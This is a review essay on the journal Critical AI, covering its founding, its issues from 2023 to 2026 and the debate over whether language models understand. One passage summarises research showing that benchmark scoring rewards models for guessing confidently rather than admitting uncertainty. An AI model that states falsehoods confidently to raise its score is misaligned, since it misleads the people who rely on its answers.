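# The journal Critical AI: its issues, contributors and reception, 2023 to 2026

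## How the journal began, and its first issue on data (2021 to 2023)

*Critical AI* is an academic journal about artificial intelligence, and many of its authors come from fields outside computer science, such as literature, anthropology, photography and art. Duke University Press launched it in October 2023 and publishes two issues a year. Its editor in chief and cofounder, Lauren M. E. Goodlad, is a professor of English at Rutgers University in New Jersey who specializes in nineteenth-century British literature. The journal is part of critical AI studies, an academic field whose members study the history, politics, culture and effects of AI.

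In Rutgers School of Arts and Sciences' *Humanities professor leads interdisciplinary effort*, an interview from late 2023, Goodlad explained that "critical" in the journal's title refers to the judgment a researcher needs to ask relevant questions and pursue them rigorously. She said the word "does not necessarily mean negative or even skeptical". The first issue is still much more sceptical than enthusiastic.

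### From working group to journal

The journal grew out of Critical AI @ Rutgers, a university initiative that began in 2018 as a working group of the Rutgers Center for Cultural Analysis. The center begins its account of the group by complaining that talk of "ethical" and "human-centered" AI keeps increasing, but humanities scholars seldom shape it. In February and March 2021, the group ran a series of talks. Sabelo Mhlambi, a computer scientist who builds language tools for African languages, spoke about AI ethics outside the West. Michele Gilman, a law professor, spoke about automated decisions that shut poor people out of jobs and housing. Safiya Noble, who wrote *Algorithms of Oppression*, spoke about discrimination in data. All three are now listed on the journal's masthead.

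The group then took up data as its subject through a partnership with the Australian National University (ANU). Rutgers and ANU ran two online workshops on it, with money from Rutgers Global and the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US federal funder. "Ethics of Data Curation" met six times between October and December 2021, and "Data Ontologies" met seven times between February and May 2022. Katherine Bode, a literary historian at ANU who works with large digital collections, organised them with Goodlad and the artist Baden Pailthorpe. Bode and the computer scientist Matthew Stone led the first session, which covered "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". In that 2021 paper, Emily M. Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues warned about large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

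Critical AI @ Rutgers' *Archived Events* (2021) lists several speakers who later appeared in the journal's first issue, mostly on the same subjects. Sasha Costanza-Chock gave an interview on design justice on 2 December 2021, and Katrina Sluis and Nicolas Malevé spoke about image datasets two weeks later. Caroline Schuster co-led a session on markets in February 2022, Christopher Newfield one on machine judgment in March, and Sam Lavigne talked about web scraping in May. The last workshop took place six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the issue came out almost a year after the release, so its arguments about data reached readers who were by then arguing about chatbots. Goodlad and Stone discussed chatbots at length in a two-part special issue in 2024.

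### The other "Critical AI" of 2023

In June 2023, four months before the launch, Duke University Press published an issue of the established literary quarterly *American Literature* titled "Critical AI: A Field in Formation". Rita Raley of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Jennifer Rhee of Virginia Commonwealth University edited it. Duke University Press' *Critical AI* (2023) page describes the issue as an overview of an emerging field, with contributions on art, race, warfare, teaching and speculative fiction. Raley later appears on the advisory board of Goodlad's journal, but the two publications have different editors and should not be cited as one.

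In their introduction, Raley and Rhee (2023) call for humanities scholars who can navigate function calls and code repositories, know the history of neural networks and of probability, and work "in proximity to the thing itself". They end with five lines of inquiry. Scholars should recover AI's long history, ask what AI does to the category of the human, study how it classifies and produces knowledge, and read its rhetoric and art. They should also help explain why a model gave the output it gave, since interpretation is literary scholars' profession. Leonard (2024) used Raley and Rhee's definition of the field in *The 2024 Critical AI Funding Landscape*, a survey of US funding. Two years after the introduction, "Critical AI" was still defined on the website behind Electrostani's *Humanities AI in 2025* (2025) as "a phrase (and now a journal)".

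### Who runs the journal, and what they accept

According to the submission rules on Duke University Press' *Critical AI* page, the editors welcome think pieces of 2,500 to 3,000 words and will consider articles of up to 8,000, including footnotes. Authors must write for readers in other disciplines, keep specialist terms to a minimum and define the ones they need. They should not explain at length how a technology works if a good explanation exists elsewhere. They should also discuss "AI" through particular applications, because the editors regard the term as partly a marketing label.

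The editors also refuse work "substantially" written by generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video). Authors may use such tools if they disclose it at the start and cite each use as they would any outside source. The press does not specify how much AI writing counts as "substantially", so the rule depends on authors' honesty and the editors' judgment of the prose.

The masthead lists 29 associate editors, most of them responsible for a named subject, and an advisory board of another 29. Noble (University of California, Los Angeles) and Abeba Birhane (Trinity College Dublin) study discrimination in search engines and in training data. Lee Vinsel (Virginia Tech) covers science and technology studies, the study of how technology and society shape each other, and Meredith Whittaker covers labour in computing. Bode and Raley come from literary study. Bender (University of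 Washington) is a computational linguist, and Arvind Narayanan (Princeton) is a computer scientist who works on privacy and fairness.

Some of the affiliations on the masthead are out of date. It lists Whittaker at the AI Now Institute, but she became president of the Signal Foundation, which runs the messaging app, in 2022. It lists Newfield at Santa Barbara, but the workshop programme of March 2022 listed him as director of research at the Independent Social Research Foundation. More important, people on the masthead did not necessarily write for the journal. Bode, Newfield, Costanza-Chock and Caroline Schuster are on it and also contributed to the first issue. Noble, Birhane, Whittaker, Bender and Narayanan are not among the contributors that Rutgers University announced, so their reputations are not evidence for what other people argued in the issue.

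### "Data Worlds"

Bode and Goodlad edited the first issue, "Data Worlds", a double issue (volume 1, numbers 1–2). The title of Goodlad's opening essay, "Humanities in the Loop", adapts the engineering phrase "human in the loop", which means a person who checks or corrects an automated system as it runs. By that stage somebody else has already decided what the system is for, and Goodlad wants that decision opened to discussion. In the interview from the same autumn, she argued that what is called AI is usually prediction from data, that the predictions are often biased against people whom the data leave out or marginalize, and that companies sell the results as "solutions" without saying what the problem was. She therefore asked what kind of progress was meant, whom it was for and what effects it had. She returned to the phrase in *Putting Humanities in the Loop* (University of California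 Press, 2026), where she gave it a broader, more political sense, that researchers, teachers, students and the public should take an active part in shaping their own futures.

The point about bias is strong, and computer scientists make it too. Goodlad also traces linear regression, a basic tool of statistical prediction, to Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics". Galton did develop the idea of regression, but mathematicians were fitting lines to data by least squares decades earlier, and a method's origin does not settle whether a present use of it is harmful. AI systems do embody contestable choices, but it doesn't follow that humanities scholars would help to make better ones. In 2023 Goodlad could point to reasonable beginnings, including teaching guidance, a public symposium and a planned institute in Pretoria, but not to an AI system that humanities scholars had improved.

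Bode and Goodlad's joint introduction turns to the theme of data. The 2021 workshop announcement gives the premise of their collaboration, which is that the leading technologies get their "intelligence" from huge stores of data, often gathered without consent, so the power to shape what AI does lies in the data. The second workshop added data's part in "world-building", meaning that whoever decides what to record, and under which headings, also decides what a system will later be able to recognise. The organisers call the power of data "determinative", which goes a little far. Two teams can train on the same data and get systems that behave differently, because they chose different objectives or corrected the model differently afterwards. But the weaker claim, that choices about data are choices about the world and should be debated in the same way, is hard to deny and is enough to unify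 the issue.

#### Newfield on epistemic equality

Newfield, a literary scholar who has written widely on the economics of universities, calls for "epistemic equality" between the humanities and the technical fields. He wants what the humanities know to count as knowledge, with the same standing as engineering, when people decide what AI is and what it should do. He had come to the subject through *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* by the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, which he reviewed for the group's blog. He and Bode also led a discussion of the book in March 2022, according to the Rutgers Center for Cognitive Science programme. Smith distinguishes reckoning, the calculation at which computers excel, from judgment, which he defines as thought committed to getting the world right and answerable for what follows.

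Smith's distinction shows that a case for epistemic equality needs three premises. The first is that "intelligence" is not a purely technical term, so a high score on an engineer's test doesn't settle whether the machine has judgment. The second is that historians, philosophers and critics have real knowledge of judgment and interpretation, not just opinions about them. The third is that AI research now treats this knowledge as advice to hear after the design is finished, if at all. If all three hold, the present ranking of the disciplines leaves out relevant knowledge, and the remedy is to give these disciplines a share in setting the questions.

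The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which can be defended in two ways. The first is to say that machines lack judgment and that the humanities know why. This ties the standing of the humanities to what machines cannot do, which is risky when machines keep improving. Perlow, in *Generative Theories, Pretrained Responses*, describes poet friends who now concede that LLMs can write poems on demand but insist that the poems lack style, or emotion, or creativity, "or something". Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, challenges an apparent consensus in the critical literature that deep learning is not intelligent at all. The second defence is that someone has to decide what counts as a good answer, and be accountable for it, however capable the system is. This defence still holds as machines improve, but equal standing on the question of purpose gives a literary scholar no special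 authority on whether a training run has gone wrong.

Equality can also fail when an engineer cites a humanities scholar and borrows the idea but gives the scholar no say in the project. *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (2025) ends with a warning against this "extraction" of humanities research by computer science. Inviting scholars to collaborate does not by itself prevent it.

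#### Photographs, markets and web pages

Malevé and Sluis's "The Photographic Pipeline of Machine Vision; or, Machine Vision's Latent Photographic Theory" is the article that the press offers to authors as a model of the journal's format. It belongs to this first issue; Lavigne refers readers to it there. Its thesis, given in the title, is that machine vision contains a theory of photography that nobody has spelled out. "Pipeline" is the engineers' word for the steps from raw data to working model. "Latent" is used by both programmers and photographers, who call an image latent when the film has recorded it but no one has developed it.

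The steps of such a pipeline are easy to follow in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. People took photographs and put them on sites such as Flickr. Researchers scraped them, and anonymous workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled them. A model then learned to match patterns of pixels to those labels. Each photographer had chosen where to stand, which lens to use, when to take the picture and what was worth photographing, but at each step it is easy to treat the photograph as a neutral record of the thing in it. Raley and Rhee give an example from art that shows the same work. Anna Ridler photographed thousands of tulips for a training set and labelled each by hand, with words like "dead", "blooming" and "some stripes".

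Malevé and Sluis had worked on this together for years; she was one of the supervisors of his doctoral thesis, *algorithms of vision*. Nor were they alone. Chávez Heras and Blanke (2020), in *On machine vision and photographic imagination*, studied a system that "watched" the BBC's television archive and found an implied optical perspective in it, a hidden camera position from which the machine saw the programmes. The argument is at its best against datasets of this kind, which consist of pictures that people took for other people. It has less grip on systems that learn from laser scans or simulated scenes, where the assumptions come from somewhere else. Malevé kept pressing the point with the people who build these systems: in 2024 he gave a keynote at a programming conference under the title *Dear Developers, What Do You Mean by Photography?*

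In *Thick Description for Critical AI*, Schuster and Schuster (2023) also criticize the emphasis on sight, in their case as a metaphor. They respond to "Seeing Like a Market", an influential essay by the sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy about how companies draw value from data collection. Schuster and Schuster accept the essay's critique but think its visual metaphor helps to make the arrangement of power, knowledge and profit look inevitable. Start-ups hope for a smooth path from data to a product that sells, and critics who describe the market as all-seeing partly confirm that hope. Schuster and Schuster propose "thick description", the anthropologist's practice of recording both what people do and what it means to them, and extend it to the body and the other senses. Their warning is useful to a journal like this one, because critics who describe every data company as all-powerful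 help to promote those companies.

In *Scrapism*, Lavigne (2023) writes as an artist and programmer, and he is the contributor most willing to use the industry's own tools. Scraping means writing a program that downloads web pages and turns them into structured data. Google does it, and GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, learned mostly from scraped pages. Lavigne observes that most web pages are now front ends to databases. Users fill those databases with facts about themselves but can see only what the interface lets through, while the company sees everything. A scraper can rebuild part of the database from outside and so see some of what the company sees. Lavigne calls scraping for artistic, political or critical ends "scrapism".

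His examples range from archiving to disruption. One bot records every change to *New York Times* headlines. During a strike at Kellogg in 2021, the programmer Sean Black flooded the company's hiring site with fake applications. Lavigne and the artist Tega Brain built a program that clicked on millions of advertisements beside news stories about climate change, to make such coverage profitable. The central example is Aaron Swartz, who in 2010 downloaded about 80 percent of JSTOR, a paid archive of scholarly articles, and faced a possible thirty-five years in prison.

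Lavigne distinguishes the scrapist's work from Google's by where the data end up. Companies enclose what they scrape, while the scrapist makes it public. The distinction is real, but it does not protect anyone for long, because an AI company can scrape whatever a scrapist makes public. It also does little to address the people in the data, who consented to neither the artist's copy nor the company's. Goodlad complained in 2026 that AI firms took most of their data without consent, compensation or credit. Lavigne would reply that private property is the problem, but that may not reassure a writer whose work both the artist and the company have copied.

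#### Design justice

The interview with Costanza-Chock, a designer and activist who was then director of research at the Algorithmic Justice League, is about consent and control. The interviewers were Mhlambi; Kate Henne, who studies regulation; and Anand Sarwate, an electrical engineer at Rutgers. Kristin Rose edited the text, which Sarwate (2023), in *2023 09 22updates*, describes as the transcript of a panel interview. Design justice is the principle that the people a technology affects, above all marginalised groups, should lead its design.

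The best-known example comes from Costanza-Chock's *Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination*. At an airport body scanner, the officer selects "male" or "female", and the machine compares the passenger with a standard body of that sex and marks differences as anomalies. A trans passenger may set it off whichever button the officer presses. The designers need not have intended this. They assumed there were only two kinds of body, and a trans colleague would probably have corrected them.

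The principle is easiest to apply to a device like the scanner, where the people harmed can be identified. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, which affects nearly everyone, and designers who follow it must still decide what to do when affected groups disagree. One answer is to build smaller systems. Raley and Rhee describe a conversational system by the artist Stephanie Dinkins, who trained it on oral histories from herself, her aunt and her niece. Everyone in the data could have a say in it, though it is much less capable than GPT-3.

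The issue also includes review essays by Heather Love of the University of Pennsylvania, Seth Perlow of Georgetown University and France Winddance Twine of the University of California, Santa Barbara.

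## The two-part special issue on large language models (2024)

After "Data Worlds", Goodlad devoted all of volume 2 to LLMs, which had been a public controversy since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. She edited it with Matthew Stone, who works on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. They called the two issues "Beyond Chatbot-K". Goodlad told University of California Press in August 2026 that technology companies mythologize version numbers to make progress look inexorable. The K presumably stands for whichever number comes next. She and Stone expected GPT-5 soon after their issue came out, but OpenAI didn't release it until August 2025.

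Goodlad says that she and Stone edited and introduced both parts, which she dates to April and October 2024. The October date is doubtful. That month the journal was still promoting the first part on the social network Mastodon as free to all readers. On 29 January 2025, *Critical AI* announced a "just-published issue" there, and in March it previewed the next one. The January issue was almost certainly number 2.2, so it probably reached readers about three months after its cover date.

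### What the editors say a chatbot is

In their introduction, Goodlad and Stone survey the harms of LLMs and attack the habit of presenting chatbots as ideal replacements for teachers, therapists and lawyers. The technical side of their case is easiest to follow in *Teaching Critical AI Literacies*, a guide for teachers. Goodlad and Stoerger (2023) wrote the first draft, and the journal's team has kept updating it. The guide draws on a history of chatbots that Stone, Goodlad and Sammons published in 2024.

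That history begins with transcription and translation. "The mail was late" and "the male was late" sound the same, so engineers built models to score which sentence a speaker was more likely to have said. Early versions captured similarities between single words. The transformer, the design behind the GPT models, processes whole sequences of words and so also captures statistical proxies for syntax. Such a model can generate text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word and adding it to the sequence.

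During training, the program adjusts a vast set of numbers, called weights, until it predicts text from the internet well. The weights become a compressed statistical summary of that text. Because the program draws from a range of likely words, it can answer the same question differently at different times.

Goodlad and Stoerger infer from this that an LLM cannot check that what it writes is true or track where it came from. Companies therefore pay large numbers of people to label data and correct outputs, and this hidden work makes the product look more intelligent than it is. Companies also have the product call itself "I", and Stone, Goodlad and Sammons say that OpenAI abandoned decades of good practice by doing this. Researchers had known since the 1960s that people readily credit a program with understanding because it converses, a tendency called the ELIZA effect after an early chatbot.

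This is a fair account of how a model learns from text, but it is incomplete for the systems companies sell in 2026. Many of them search the web before they answer. The guide acknowledges this in a footnote and warns that the links may not be the real source of the answer. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes successful approaches more likely. A model trained this way has done more than imitate what people wrote. In 2026, Goodlad described "reasoning" models as ones that slow down to compare possible outputs, a description that leaves out how they were trained.

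The editors put "generative AI" in quotation marks because they consider it a marketing phrase. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the problem to the 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name. John McCarthy and his colleagues needed a label that would tie together unrelated problems, appeal to a funder and distance them from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics. Engineers have since spoken of programs that "learn" and "reason". Customers often take these words literally, although Stone, Goodlad and Sammons say that the engineers of the Siri era understood them as shorthand.

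The complaint is stronger against "AI" than against "generative", which has an ordinary technical sense (the model generates the next word). The proposed replacements are slanted too. Bender prefers "synthetic media machines", which doesn't suit a program that repairs software. Chiang's "applied statistics" is broad enough to include opinion polls.

### Conrad's rights for teachers and students

Kathryn Conrad, a professor of English at the University of Kansas who usually writes about Irish modernism, contributed "A Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights for Education". The editors put it online in July 2023, when they still planned to publish the issue in February. According to eCampus News' *Author outlines a 'Bill of Rights' for AI in education*, the editors wanted people to have it while discussing what to do about AI in education.

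Conrad complains that companies built chatbots without consulting teachers or students, then pressed schools to adopt them. She starts from a document that the Biden White House issued in 2022, which had no legal force. It said that people should have safe and effective systems, protection from discrimination by algorithms, control over their data, notice and explanation when an automated system affects them, and a human alternative. Conrad wants all of this made law. Conrad (2023), in *Sneak Preview*, the version posted ahead of the issue, then proposes five rights for educators:

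- a say in which systems their institution buys and how it uses them, with a chance for experts to question the vendors first
- a say in the institution's policies on AI
- institutional support for training, so that learning about AI does not simply add to their workload
- the decision whether to use AI in their own courses, without pressure or penalty, so long as they respect students' rights
- protection from any system that infringes their legal rights

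Students get six:

- clear guidance on whether and how they may use AI, and on which tools suit which assignment
- freedom to ask about AI before they hand in work, without reprisal or suspicion
- the option to refuse assignments that may expose their creative work to surveillance or unpaid use
- an appeal against false accusations of using AI, with a chance to show their work and the same standard of evidence as in other misconduct cases
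- notice when a machine helps to assess them, a qualified human who makes the final decision, and the choice of a human assessor
- protection from any system that infringes their legal rights

The right of appeal has the most evidence behind it. Conrad cites a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, who found that AI-text detectors are biased against non-native writers of English. She also cites the Texas professor who failed a whole class after ChatGPT wrongly identified their papers as its own writing. She notes that the European Union's AI Act puts automated assessment in the "highest category of risk", which is the highest the Act permits, since it bans some other uses outright.

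Other parts of the list need more work. The last right in each half covers only what is already illegal, so it adds little until legislators enact the rest. Because teachers are free to decide, a student with five courses may face five different rules. The list also includes no right to *use* a system, an omission that would matter to a dyslexic student whose teacher bans them all. Conrad hopes for LLMs trained on ethically obtained data and designed with teachers and students, and does not want to banish the technology.

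### Photographs of the dead

Maurice Wallace and Matthew Peeler's "Harriet Tubman's Deep Voice" is about using technology to imitate the dead, who cannot object. According to the preview from Rutgers University, it opens in early 2021, when the genealogy company MyHeritage and the Israeli firm D-ID launched "Deep Nostalgia", a program that makes the faces in customers' old photographs smile, blink and glance sideways. The paper moves from faces to speech with Tubman, who escaped from slavery in Maryland and led others out. Goodlad and Stoerger cite Wallace and Peeler on chatbots that impersonate historical figures, with her as the example.

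The problem with such a product is that a photograph records how a face looked for a moment, not how the person smiled, so the program has to take the smile from other people's faces. The customer sees an ancestor's face making a stranger's movements. The gap between the person and the imitation is wider with Tubman, who never learned to read or write. Her words survive because other people, often white, wrote them down as they saw fit. A chatbot that answers as "I, Harriet Tubman" adds another author and hides all the earlier ones.

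Audiences know that an actor is acting and can name the scriptwriter, which weakens the defense someone could offer for the chatbot, that actors have always done this. A label would fix part of the problem, but it wouldn't answer a descendant who thinks that no company should sell Tubman's voice, even in a perfect imitation.

### Fumes

In "The Fumes of AI", the media scholar Mél Hogan writes about environmental damage. In a passage that Goodlad and Stoerger quote, Hogan begins with direct harms: the pollution from training LLMs, the exhaust of the cars that collect data for self-driving systems, and the destruction that military drones cause. She then asks readers to consider how closely the AI industry works with mining and fossil fuel companies, which have been "destroying any kind of sustainable conditions for life on earth" for centuries. This claim is broader than the usual one about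 electricity, because measurements of data centres' electricity use would not include the harm done if a model helped an oil company extract more oil.

Hogan's examples show that AI is used in dirty industries, but not how much worse it makes them. The guide gives figures only for electricity. Data centres used 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023, and one forecast is that by 2028 AI will use as much as 22 percent of American households. Most of the 2023 total was not for AI. Researchers for Greenpeace estimate that specialised AI hardware accounted for about 14 percent of data centres' energy use that year, and they expect 47 percent by 2030. So the case depends on growth, and on what the electricity replaces or delays. The guide also gives an estimate that a question to ChatGPT takes ten times the energy of a web search, but such figures quickly go out of date as chips and models change.

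Software that finds oil can also find geothermal heat, and Goodlad herself accepts that machine learning may improve the interpretation of climate data. Hogan's point about the oil companies is therefore mostly about who buys the technology and what they use it for.

### Search, and who cleans up after it

In the second part, Leslie Allison and Tiffany DeRewal's "Where Knowledge Begins? Generative AI as Search and the Problem of Friction" examines what happens to research when a chatbot replaces a search engine. Designers call whatever slows a user down "friction", and they usually try to remove it. For a student, some of that friction is the work of research, such as opening a page, seeing who wrote it, and trying another if it doesn't answer the question. Allison and DeRewal argue that generative AI makes it harder both to find trustworthy sources and to recognize them. Their criticism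 includes chatbots that cite sources, since they evaluated Perplexity, a service that gives links with its answers.

The guide gives examples of how this goes wrong. In May 2024, Google's AI Overview falsely described Barack Obama as the first Muslim president of the United States. In 2025, the *Columbia Journalism Review* tested eight AI search tools by asking them to identify news articles. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, signalled doubt in 15 answers and never declined to answer.

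Those tests are now old, and better systems would weaken an argument based only on error rates. Allison and DeRewal's point about knowing *when* a source is trustworthy holds up better, because a student who reads only a correct summary still gets no practice in telling good sources from bad ones. But friction is not good in itself; library catalogues removed much of it, and few scholars want it back. The effect on readers depends largely on whether they open the links.

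According to Goodlad and Stoerger's summary in number 2.2, Elizabeth Losh argues that technology companies shift the burdens of faulty systems onto teachers, librarians, students and parents. A librarian who spends an afternoon looking for a book that a chatbot made up is doing unpaid quality control for its developer. Companies don't include that time in their accounts, so a claim that chatbots save labour may only mean that someone else is doing the work. Unlike Hogan's argument, Losh's becomes weaker as the systems make fewer mistakes.

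### Bender and Chiang on machines that do not think

The first part also has a conversation between Emily Bender, a linguist who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", and Ted Chiang, who writes science fiction and essays on AI. *Critical AI* announced it only as a "transcribed interview", with no place or date. It may be a transcript of a public event that Clarion West's *Wishful Thinking & AI* (2023) advertised for 10 November 2023 at Town Hall Seattle, with Tom Nissley as moderator. The speakers match and the timing would fit, but this is not enough evidence to cite the event as the published conversation.

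The event is still a good guide to what the two thought at the time. GeekWire reported that Bender refused to use generative AI or to read what others made with it. She called its output "papier-mâché language" that represents nobody's experience. She did not object to spell-checkers or machine translation. She wanted OpenAI to be accountable for everything ChatGPT produces.

Chiang was "confident that they're not thinking". He worried that companies profit when customers take a product for a person, as Amazon would if people came to feel that Alexa deserves respect. He also noted that rats learned to drive tiny cars in 24 trials, while game-playing programs needed millions to master chess or Go. By that measure, he said, AI was worse than mice at acquiring skills. The comparison leaves out the eyes, balance and curiosity that evolution had given the rats before their first trial, and it's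 hard to say how many trials those should count for.

### Meaning and ability

Bender and Goodlad's claim that LLMs do not understand language is about meaning. Goodlad explained it to University of California Press using the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's idea that a sign joins a signifier, such as the written word "tree", to a signified, the concept of a tree. LLMs train only on signifiers. People also speak because they want someone to know something, and LLMs lack this desire, which Goodlad describes with Jacques Derrida's phrase *vouloir-dire*, literally "the desire to say". An LLM can produce a letter of condolence without being sorry or having a friend to console.

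In *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, an interview in the Los Angeles Review of Books, Chiang imagines a printer that prints bumper stickers with the words "Baby don't hurt me". Printing faster and in bolder letters would make it a better printer but bring it no closer to feeling pain. The analogy works well for feeling but less well for thinking, where it matters how the machine got the answer. A pocket calculator that displays "17 × 23 = 391" has multiplied the numbers, while a printer that prints the same line hasn't.

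Readers may easily infer that a model that does not understand also cannot do difficult intellectual work, and the journal's team encourages that inference. Goodlad and Stoerger say that LLMs cannot distinguish truth from falsehood, attribute their errors to a lack of "fundamental understanding" and describe chatbot writing as "simplistic, derivative, or inaccurate". In August 2026 Goodlad said there was "hardly a sentence" in the special issue that she would not firmly stand behind.

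Two months later, OpenAI (2026) published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Its models found the proof on 18 October, and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, followed the next day. The theorem implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which mathematicians had previously settled only up to three. In the same month, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted a central assumption about which problems are hard for computers and reported that a model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

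As a claim about ability, "they only recombine what people wrote" is false, or recombination is far more powerful than the phrase suggests. Hidden workers can't explain these results either, because they may have taught the models a lot of mathematics but could not have given them a proof that nobody had.

Bender and Goodlad could reasonably reply that formal proof is the one kind of writing in which form is enough. Lean accepts or rejects a proof by its symbols and rules, whatever anyone meant by them, so a system that has only form should do best there. Mathematicians asked the question in 1991, and they are the ones who care about the answer. On this view, the October results are consistent with the claim about meaning.

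But although Lean can check a proof, somebody or something has to find it among an enormous number of useless ones, and mathematicians would normally call the ability to do that understanding. If Bender and Goodlad say that it isn't understanding, then a system can do research mathematics without understanding, and they can no longer argue that models lack an ability because they lack understanding. If they say that it is, then the models have some understanding. It's hard to see how they can both keep the thesis about meaning and use it to predict what chatbots will fail at.

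Celis Bueno and Markelj (2024), in *Towards a Posthumanist Critique of Large Language Models*, object to judging LLMs by comparison with humans. They call Bender's approach anthropocentric and think it insufficient for grasping what LLMs are. They want a different critique of LLMs, not a defence of them. They are right that listing what a machine lacks compared with a person explains little about what it does. But the human comparison is still the right one for a lonely teenager who believes that a chatbot cares. In that case, the claim about meaning matters in practice, and no theorem affects it.

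### What survives better models

Much of the special issue's criticism does not depend on the claim about the models' ability. The journalist Billy Perrigo reported in 2023 that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers paid less than $2 an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic. Low pay and exposure to disturbing material wrong those workers however capable the product is. If anything, a more capable product makes the wage harder to excuse, since there is more money to share.

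A writer whose book a company copied without consent also has a complaint that doesn't depend on how well the model writes. The courts have so far treated that complaint more narrowly than the journal does. In the case Anthropic settled in 2025 for about $3,000 a book, Judge William Alsup objected to the pirated copies but not to the training. Most of the rights Conrad proposes don't depend on the quality of the technology either. A student can reasonably want a human to decide a grade even if a machine would grade more consistently, because a human can answer for the decision. Only her warning that AI detectors are "at present fallible" depends on how well current technology works.

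The environmental argument depends partly on what the models produce. They use electricity and water regardless, but whether that use was wasteful depends on what people got in return. In 2024 an author could treat the return as mediocre essays and say no more. Anyone who makes Hogan's argument now has to say whether a proof of the Kakeya conjecture is worth the pollution, and who should have been asked.

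## The issues of 2025 and 2026: error, judgment, images and infrastructure

In volume 3, most authors turned from what a chatbot is to what happens when people depend on AI. Number 3.1 came out in April 2025 with Jakko Kemper's essay on image-making and, according to *Critical AI*'s posts, Purnima Mankekar's article on data in India. The journal promoted both in November 2025 alongside pieces by Johan Fredrikzon, Luke Fernandez and Aarthi Vadde, a few weeks after promoting an essay by three artists. All six pieces are therefore probably in 3.1. "Unmaking AI", by Luke Munn and three co-authors, is in 3.2, which the journal was promoting in February 2026.

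By July 2026, *Critical AI*'s homepage was offering issue 4.1 free for a limited period. The homepage did not list any of the issue's articles or mention issue 4.2, which would complete the volume that Duke University Press lists as current.

### Fredrikzon on error

In "Rethinking Error", Fredrikzon proposes the term "epistemological indifference" for what developers call hallucination, such as a chatbot's invention of a court case. An LLM writes false sentences the same way it writes true ones, by choosing likely words, so it is misleading to use a word that suggests a lapse in a system that otherwise perceives the facts.

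Fredrikzon is a historian of technology at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, with a master's degree in computer science. In November 2023, while the article was still forthcoming, he spoke to a Swedish foundation for legal information. KTH's *Johan Fredrikzon* (2023) argues that LLMs cannot tell true from false because they cannot represent knowledge. The problem had already affected legal work that June, when a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

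Fredrikzon thought lawyers could use generative AI for fast rough drafts and supply the careful consideration themselves, which he called "Judgment as Labor". He also objected to defining human work as whatever machines cannot do. But he thought generative AI was unfit to do anything useful on its own, and the mathematical results of October 2026 have made that view outdated.

"Indifference" has its own problem, because it also describes a state of mind. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined a bullshitter as someone who does not care whether what he says is true, and such a person is capable of caring. An LLM that merely lacks the concept of truth is no more indifferent to it than a thermometer is. Still, the word is an improvement because it places the fault in the ordinary working of the system rather than in an occasional breakdown.

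The argument's description of how chatbots learn from text doesn't depend on how often they are wrong. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, likewise hold that the models' relation to knowledge diverges sharply from people's, a claim that a low error rate would not refute. But the claim that LLMs *cannot* tell true from false is about ability, and it was already too strong in 2022. That year Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models estimate the probability that their own answers were correct. On multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, the large models' estimates matched their accuracy well. The estimates were less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of task.

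A model can hold some information about whether an answer is true and still state a false one with confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, attribute this to the way developers score models. The usual test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30 percent chance of being right therefore gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. If a wrong answer lost a point, the guess would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and the model would score higher by abstaining.

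On this account, some of the indifference belongs to the people who chose the scoring rule. That explanation should suit Johan Fredrikzon's current project, which his KTH staff profile describes as a history of AI from 1940 to 1990 that asks how notions of error have shaped what counts as intelligence. A benchmark that treats a confident falsehood and an honest "I don't know" as equally bad is a very good example of that influence.

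Others still use the word "hallucination." *New sources of inaccuracy*, a 2025 commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, defines hallucinations as plausible outputs with fabricated or inaccurate content. It acknowledges that filters and web search make chatbots more accurate, but says that errors persist because the models still predict the next likely word. This explains why chatbots make errors, but not why one product makes many more than another.

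Error rates can differ greatly between AI tools. In the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s 2025 test of AI search tools, Perplexity answered 37 percent of the questions wrongly, and Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, 94 percent.

Both tools run on LLMs, so epistemological indifference cannot explain the gap between them. It also does not fit an answer that is merely out of date, since a model may have learned last year's voting deadline perfectly. An election clerk can also be out of date, but a good one knows that deadlines change and looks them up, and developers can design a chatbot to do the same.

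Lower error rates would not solve the problem, because people check less when a system is usually right. Suppose 1,000 voters ask a chatbot that is wrong 30 percent of the time, and nine in ten of them check the answer. About 30 end up misinformed. If the error rate falls to 5 percent and only one in five still checks, the number rises to 40. These figures are invented, but they show that Fredrikzon's argument can hold up against better models only if it focuses on when a reader can safely stop checking, and much less on what the model cannot do.

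### Calculation and judgment

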